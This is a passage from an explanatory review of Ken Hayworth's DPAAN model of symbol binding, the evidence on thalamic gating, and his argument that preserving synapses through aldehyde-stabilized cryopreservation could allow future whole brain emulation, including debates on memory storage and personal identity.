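Animals perform worse when experimenters block part of such a route. Mo and colleagues (2024) trained mice to distinguish textures with their whiskers. The mice made more errors when the researchers silenced the input from the primary touch area to the thalamus. Neurons in the secondary touch area also switched their preference from the rewarded texture to the other one, although their overall response to textures did not change. McKinnon and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss when they silenced the input from the primary visual area to the thalamus in mice that were judging the orientation of stripes.

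A 2024 experiment by Lam and colleagues is the evidence most favorable to the idea of a thalamic switchboard. Tree shrews had to notice when a rule had changed. Silencing the route from the cingulate cortex to the thalamus delayed the switch to the new rule, while silencing the direct route from the cingulate to the prefrontal cortex had no effect. This suggests that the thalamus can matter even when a direct connection exists.

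However, blocking a pathway shows only that the animal needs it, whereas the DPAAN requires the brain itself to open and close the pathway so that a chosen symbol reaches a chosen slot. Koster and Mo also point out that no study in behaving animals has isolated a complete route from cortex to thalamus to cortex. Silencing the first step affects everything the thalamic neurons connect to, including the striatum, part of the basal ganglia.

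Two anatomical findings make it harder to treat the thalamus as a set of independent switches. First, most neurons in the relevant parts of the thalamus branch to several cortical areas, and perhaps fewer than 20% project to just one. Opening such a relay would copy a symbol to several slots. That is sometimes useful, as when "increment" copies a number to two slots, but a DPAAN also needs to send a symbol to one slot alone. Second, thalamic connections back to primary sensory areas are weak and mainly adjust existing activity, so they may be unable to force a slot into a new pattern. A DPAAN must be able to copy in both directions.

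It is also unclear whether the thalamus carries the content at all. When Neske and Cardin (2025) silenced direct inputs to a higher visual area in mice, its neurons responded less to visual contrast. Silencing the thalamic inputs had only a moderate effect, and those inputs carried more information about arousal and movement than the direct ones.

Michael Halassa goes further. His laboratory studies the mediodorsal thalamus, the part of the thalamus most closely connected with the prefrontal cortex, and in *A Decade of Thalamus* (2025) he argues that it helps the cortex form and maintain its own patterns rather than relaying content. In his group's experiments, mice received a cue to attend to either a light or a sound. A typical mediodorsal neuron responded similarly in both cases. With this region silenced, the cue still reached the prefrontal cortex, but neurons there could no longer form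 a stable pattern for the rule. In a later task, mediodorsal neurons signaled which set of cues was in use, but not the individual cue or the rule it stood for.

A relay that copied symbols would have to respond differently to each symbol, so these results count against the 2018 model, at least for the mediodorsal thalamus. They fit the 2012 version somewhat better, because there symbols travel along direct cortical connections and the neurons that control the transfer behave the same way whichever symbol is moving. But in Halassa's account, the thalamus strengthens connections within the prefrontal cortex, which is different from opening a path between two slots.

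Results from primates don't settle the matter. Halassa also reports a 2025 brain-imaging study of people learning rules that reversed without warning, in which interactions between prefrontal areas appeared to depend on the thalamus when people changed their behavior. Such imaging can show that activity in two areas varies together, but not what one transmits to the other. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (2026) describes experiments that applied ultrasound to the thalamus of macaques. Afterward, the monkeys' decisions to switch options depended relatively more on uncertainty about the option they had just chosen, and less on their estimate that the options had reversed in value. This is causal evidence that the thalamus affects switching, but it could do so by amplifying, integrating or routing signals.

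The basal ganglia's role is uncertain too. In the standard gating account, they inhibit the thalamus most of the time and let a signal through by pausing. Schwab, Kase and colleagues (2020), in *Neural activity during a simple reaching task in macaques*, found activity that conflicts with this account. The result comes from a movement task and may not extend to moving symbols between areas involved in thought, but it weakens the case for treating the basal ganglia as simple gates.

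Researchers have proposed several other roles for the thalamus. *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* (2025) lists gatekeeper, switchboard, hub and blackboard, and notes that these roles may be compatible. As a hub, the thalamus would combine signals before passing them on. As a blackboard, it would store information that cortical areas write and read. Koster and Mo favor the view that the thalamus is an integrator, which combines sensory signals with information about the task and the animal's internal state. The experiments so far fit that view at least as well as they fit a switchboard.

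### Predictions and reception

Even clear evidence of gating would not show that the brain uses a DPAAN, because other models also need gates. In a table of possible cortical operations, Marcus and colleagues place the DPAAN in "higher cortical areas", along with the prefrontal pointer scheme and Eliasmith's vector binding. The basal ganglia provide the gates in the pointer scheme, and thalamic signals provide them in vector binding. Marblestone (2017), in *Integrating Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, also cites a model by Stewart, Eliasmith and colleagues in which the thalamus gates "copy and paste" operations between cortical buffers under the control of the basal ganglia. That model uses the same kind of switch as Hayworth and Marblestone's but a different code for the symbols.

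The DPAAN makes more distinctive predictions about the equality detectors and the shared attractors. The brain should contain neurons that respond whenever two areas hold the same symbol, whatever the symbol is. Opening the path from one area to another should also produce the second area's own pattern for the transferred symbol, even if the brain has never made that transfer before. Testing this would require recording from many neurons in both areas while controlling the path between them. No experiment appears to have set out to test either prediction, and none of the thalamic studies above comes close.

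Marcus and colleagues found the theory appealing because it relies on familiar mechanisms such as Hebbian learning and attentional spotlights. They called their table preliminary and did not rank its entries. Much of the theory's visible uptake comes from one of those colleagues, Marblestone, and is evidence of a well-placed researcher's sustained interest more than of wide adoption. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) cites the 2012 paper, and Marblestone then co-wrote the 2018 preprint. A Stanford course in 2019 assigned the preprint as secondary reading for a session he presented.

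Marblestone's views had also changed by then. The approach behind the table explained the brain as a collection of basic computations, and in his 2017 slides he labels that approach "outdated". He puts more weight there on what each brain area learns to optimize, but still includes specialized systems such as gated relays in the thalamus. He treats it as an open research question whether the brain has a dedicated system for variable binding.

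## What Hayworth concludes must be preserved and emulated

Hayworth's interest in ACT-R is partly practical. He wants to know what a preserved brain must retain for a future computer to run its mind, which he calls mind uploading and others call whole brain emulation. He argues that the mind runs on productions and chunks, and that the best neural models store these mainly in synapses onto spiny neurons, whose branches have tiny protrusions called dendritic spines. Electron microscopes can show those synapses and indicate roughly how strong each one is. He concludes that a method that preserves the synapses preserves what an emulation needs.

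Hayworth outlined this view in *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*, a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He defended it against the skeptic Peter Kassan in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* (2015). In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018), he used it to argue that hospitals should be able to offer brain preservation to terminally ill patients.

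### Why he starts from ACT-R

Muehlhauser questioned the use of ACT-R as a starting point. It did not seem to appear in the 1,100 pages of the *Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Neuroscience* or the 1,800 pages of the *Encyclopedia of Behavioral Neuroscience*, and he rarely saw anyone but its proponents mention it.

Hayworth agreed that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of ACT-R, but said that it belongs to cognitive science, which describes the mind in terms of symbols and algorithms. He counted 1,035 publications on the ACT-R website. In his view, neuroscientists who skip that level of description are like someone trying to explain Microsoft Word transistor by transistor.

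This explains why ACT-R is little known among neuroscientists, but a publication count shows only that many people find a framework useful. Modelers choose the productions and chunks for each task, so ACT-R can fit many results. When Muehlhauser asked for a surprising prediction that had come true, Hayworth cited an ACT-R model that predicted the size and timing of activity in brain scans, though ACT-R had been developed for years without such data. But he added that novel predictions were the wrong test, because ACT-R is a summary of known results and changes when it turns out to be wrong. That makes ACT-R reasonable as a summary, but it is risky to use it to decide which parts of a brain need not be preserved.

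The rest of Hayworth's argument relies little on ACT-R, because any theory in which a mind depends on learned rules and facts leads to the question of where the brain stores them.

### Where the brain keeps rules and facts

Hayworth's answer draws on standard models of four memory systems.

| Region | What it learns | Counterpart in ACT-R | Neurons whose spines store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Facts and events, often after one exposure | Chunks | Dentate, CA3 and CA1 cells |
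| Striatum | Sequences of actions or thoughts | Productions | Medium spiny neurons |
| Cortex | Perceptual categories, plus older knowledge from the hippocampus and striatum | Perceptual modules and well-practiced productions | Pyramidal cells |
| Amygdala | Emotional associations | None given | Pyramidal cells of the lateral amygdala |

In all four models, learning strengthens or weakens synapses that use the transmitter glutamate and sit on dendritic spines. Hayworth takes this agreement as evidence for a common mechanism of long-term memory.

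His favorite experiment comes from Haruo Kasai's laboratory, where researchers gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collected only in recently strengthened spines and made them shrink under a flash of light. After the mice had learned a motor task, shrinking those spines disrupted the new skill, but shrinking spines strengthened by a different task did not. In *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, Hayworth called the results "breathtaking" but wanted other laboratories to replicate them before anyone got too enthusiastic. The results suggest that the skill depended on those synapses. They don't show that the synapses held everything the mice had learned, since damage to any part essential to the skill would also disrupt it.

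The main objection is that nobody has established that synapses are where long-term memory resides. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Hayworth quotes a claim of "general consensus" from a 2016 forum, Poo's *What is memory?*, but its abstract calls the mechanism of memory one of biology's great unsolved problems. In the prize document, Hayworth himself describes the existing evidence as "nowhere near sufficient to prove" that preserving the visible structure of synapses is enough. He also names a possible exception, the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which seem to store learned timing within the cell.

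A newer result complicates the picture. Carboncopies (2025), which runs a journal club on decoding memories, circulated the abstract of a study that compared the wiring of neurons with their activity during learning. Neurons active during learning showed no strong preference for connecting to each other. Instead, they gained contact sites that each served several partners, whether or not those partners had been active too, and some individual synapses grew. This is good news for preservation, since learning left marks that a microscope could see. It is less good for the DPAAN, whose simplest learning rule strengthens excitatory connections between neurons that are active together. (The rule concerns strength as well as the number of connections, so the study does not refute it.)

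### What the microscope can recover

A map of neural connections is of limited use without their strengths. Hayworth cites several kinds of evidence that a synapse's size indicates its strength. When researchers use light to release glutamate onto a single spine, larger spines respond more strongly because they carry more receptors. Repeating the stimulus in a way that strengthens the synapse also enlarges the spine. And when one neuron makes two synapses onto another, so that both have the same history of activity, the two spines are nearly identical in size.

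Synapse size still gives only an estimate of a synapse's response. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues report in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) that size and cell type predict a substantial fraction of the variation in response for some kinds of synapse. But similar-looking synapses can behave differently, and some that look normal may be silent.

Hayworth expects networks with attractors to tolerate considerable error, because they complete patterns from imperfect input. He makes this point about ion channels, the proteins that control a neuron's electrical behavior, but it applies to synapses too. In the earlier example of two 100-neuron slots, suppose a scan misjudges every connection between them by a random amount about as large as a typical connection. With four stored symbols, each neuron in the receiving slot still gets a push of 100 toward the correct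 state, while the typical interference rises from 17 to about 26, so almost every neuron ends up in the correct state. With 14 symbols, close to the network's limit, interference rises from 36 to about 52, and about 3% of the neurons start in the wrong state. Random errors therefore do little harm in a network well below its capacity. But if a whole class of synapses were stronger than it looked, the errors would not average out.

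Hayworth sets the required resolution at about 10 nanometers, fine enough to trace the brain's connections without ambiguity. In 2015 he estimated that roughly 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes would need ten years to image a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the data would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. In 2025, the largest human sample imaged at synaptic resolution was about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

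Preservation is much further along. Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy published a method called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation in 2015. They pump glutaraldehyde, a deadly fixative, through the blood vessels of an anesthetized animal. It bonds the brain's proteins together and stops metabolism almost at once. After 45 minutes they start to add a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and raise its concentration to 65% over about four hours. They can then cool the brain to −135°C, where it turns solid without forming ice. Hayworth examined samples from several brains preserved this way and found the circuitry in excellent condition throughout. His foundation had helped to fund the research, so he had an interest in the result, but the micrographs show synapses clearly.

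The method rules out biological revival, which Hayworth accepts because he is counting on emulation. He also acknowledges flaws in the published results, including lost space between cells. A harder problem is that the results came from healthy laboratory animals, while most people die after a period of poor blood flow, which damages the brain before anyone can preserve it. Hayworth proposes performing the procedure as a form of euthanasia, with the patient under anesthesia, and then checking small tissue samples under a microscope.

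### Understanding the brain or copying it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, proposed a route that needs no theory like ACT-R. The interview quotes them as saying that an emulation requires only a database of the necessary low-level facts about a brain and the local rules for how its state changes from moment to moment. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

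Hayworth thinks this could work in principle but doubts that anyone will do it that way. His analogy is the invention of the airplane. A philosopher could have argued that flying machines must be possible, since an engineer could always copy a bird down to its flapping wings. The Wright brothers needed to understand lift, drag and thrust. Hayworth likewise thinks emulation will require an understanding of the brain at four levels:

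1. Philosophical theories of consciousness and the self.
2. Cognitive models such as ACT-R.
3. Abstract neural networks for memory, perception and learning.
4. Electrical and molecular models of real neurons.

He considers the link between cognitive models and abstract neural networks one of the weakest, and he developed the DPAAN to strengthen it.

Understanding the brain would also permit shortcuts in emulating it. Several kinds of cortical neuron inhibit their neighbors and so limit how many cells are active at once. In the interview, Hayworth makes the deliberately controversial prediction that an emulation won't model these neurons in detail, because a program can simply limit the number of active cells. He expects experiments to show which shortcuts are safe long before anyone tries to emulate a human.

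A fly model shows how such a shortcut could go wrong. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, simulated the mushroom body, where fruit flies learn about odors, and replaced its inhibition with a direct limit on activity. The limit also had to set each cell type's share of the activity. When one type, which makes up about 18% of the cells, had less than 18% of the activity, the model with the real wiring often learned better than one with shuffled wiring and never learned worse. Imaging of real flies suggests that this type's share is about 44%, but at that share the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Liu attributes the failure to the model, since flies do learn. Getting the overall level of activity right was not enough, because learning also depended on how the activity was divided among cell types, which the wiring diagram did not specify.

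The dispute matters much less for preservation than for emulation. Whichever approach turns out to be right, someone who doesn't yet know which details are dispensable should keep as many as possible. Hayworth's 2018 proposal is also closer to the roadmap. It would divide each neuron into electrical compartments, fill in typical ion-channel densities for its cell type, and estimate synaptic strengths from the scan. If that weren't enough, stains would label the key channels before scanning, a step he considers speculative.

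### What structure predicts so far

In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about these questions for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Thirty-three had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details.

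They were much less confident that anyone could read memories from structure alone. Of those asked, 45.6% agreed that a snapshot of a brain that included its biomolecules would in principle reveal at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed.

| Question about an ideally preserved brain | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Does it retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
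| Could it support an emulation with the same memories, using recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same animal before death? | 62% |

Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few respondents may hold the middling view that the 41% median suggests. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a cryonics organization, though the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. The survey is good evidence that Hayworth's view of memory is mainstream and that his conclusion about emulation is contested, but it can't show who is right.

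Small animals offer a more direct test. Models built from the fruit fly's connectome have correctly predicted neural responses and the roles of circuits in feeding and grooming. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring function directly from structure an unsolved problem. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behavior as unresolved even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and an almost complete connectome. A connectome alone does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so modelers infer this from the predicted transmitter. They also have to assume how the number of synapses translates into connection strength, as the 2026 review *Connectomes* points out.

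Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. Liu also modeled the fly's internal compass, in which a persistent patch of activity, an attractor, represents the direction the fly is facing. Whatever values Liu gave the neurons' unmeasured properties, the attractor needed the real layout of connections. So wiring can determine which kinds of attractor a circuit has, even if it doesn't determine everything the circuit does.

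Kording and colleagues, who include Hayworth's co-author Marblestone, conclude that connections and cell shapes alone are not enough. They propose training a machine-learning system on tissue in which researchers have measured both the molecules at each synapse and the synapse's behavior. The system would then estimate how synapses behave in tissue that has only been scanned. These paired data do not yet exist at scale, and the group suggests the retina or *C. elegans* as an early test.

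If this works, it would support Hayworth's case for preservation but undermine the claim that connections are enough. The system could learn from other tissue, so nobody would need recordings from the preserved person. But the scan would have to show molecules, and standard electron microscopy shows few of them. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail, can label proteins and has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometers. Glutaraldehyde holds most proteins in place, so a brain preserved today may contain the information even if Hayworth's original scanning plan would miss it.

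### How much depends on the DPAAN

Hayworth's argument for preservation depends very little on the DPAAN. In the 2015 article, he cites his 2012 paper only for a question he considers open, how the basal ganglia could handle syntax. The argument requires that synapses, perhaps with some of the molecules around them, store long-term memory. That could be true even if the brain binds symbols by synchrony or vector arithmetic, because those models also store learned knowledge in connections. Even if the DPAAN is right, electron microscopy could prove inadequate if the strengths of the connections depend on molecules it cannot detect.

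If the DPAAN is right, though, long-range connections deserve special care. This is an inference from the design that Hayworth doesn't make in these works. A slot's pattern for red means red only through its links to vision, speech and the other slots. Someone with a perfect map of one slot could identify every pattern it can hold without knowing what any of them meant. Hayworth imagines future technicians labeling each attractor in the cortex with the concept it represents. To do this in a DPAAN, they would have to follow each attractor's connections to other areas.

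Losing a random tenth of the connections between two slots would matter little, for the same reason that random errors in connection strength matter little, but losing the whole bundle would cut the slots off from each other even if every synapse within them survived. Scanning poses a similar risk. Jain and Lichtman (2026) note that a neuron's partners are often far away, and that a mistake early in tracing a long axon assigns all the synapses beyond it to the wrong cell. In the interview, Hayworth expected signs of symbol-level operations to emerge once researchers could map the long connections between regions of a single mouse brain.

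In the DPAAN, the circuits that control copying are also indispensable. Hayworth's list of synapses that any preservation method must retain covers the four regions in the table above, and he adds the thalamus and cerebellum in a footnote. If thalamic relays move symbols between slots, as he and Marblestone proposed in 2018, the thalamus is as essential as the cortex.

The symbols in the slots at the moment of preservation would be lost, because a slot holds its symbol as ongoing activity. The person would lose a train of thought but keep the vocabulary, rules and facts. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that long-term memories similarly survive surgery that cools the body and stops the circulation, which can silence the brain's electrical activity.

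### The self as a program

Someone might object that even a perfect emulation would be unconscious, or would be conscious but a different person. Hayworth answers the first objection with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The brain maintains a self-model, a set of data that represents perceptions, feelings and decisions as belonging to a single "I". Hayworth identifies this self-model with the ACT-R chunks that describe the self and the productions that record and interpret them. On this account, feeling pain consists partly of the self-model representing the pain and the rest of the system giving top priority to the goal of stopping it. An emulation with the same chunks and productions would therefore feel pain too.

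Kassan objected that a computer model can never substitute for the thing it models. Hayworth agrees that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does real arithmetic, because a calculator's only function is to process information. He then imagines replacing a person's retina with a device that sends the same signals to the brain. The person would still see. If the device can replace the retina, a larger one could replace the visual cortex, and eventually the whole brain, without changing what the person does or says.

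The argument is convincing about behavior, provided the replacements reproduce every signal, but less convincing about experience. Someone who doubts that a simulation can be conscious will still expect the fully simulated person to report experiences, because the thought experiment guarantees those reports. Hayworth answers that neuroscience has found no special set of neurons that a simulation could not replace. This weakens the doubter's position somewhat, but his conclusion still depends on the premise that the right information processing is sufficient for consciousness.

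He infers from the same premise that the copy would be the person. "A copy of a program is that program, period," he writes. If a scan produced two emulations, both would remember the same life and then diverge, which he does not consider a serious problem.

The usual objection is that this confuses having the same kind of mind with being the same individual. Two processes can run the same program, but stopping one does not stop the other. A dying patient may care more about whether they will wake up than about whether someone with their memories will. Neither ACT-R nor the DPAAN can settle this, because both describe what a mind does and would apply equally to the original and the copy.

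By 2018 Hayworth had become less categorical. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, he accepts that someone might reasonably refuse preservation because they don't regard a copy as survival. He says there is probably no definitive answer to whether it is, because people disagree about what personal identity is. He maintains that such doubts are no reason to deny the procedure to a patient who sees it as their only chance.
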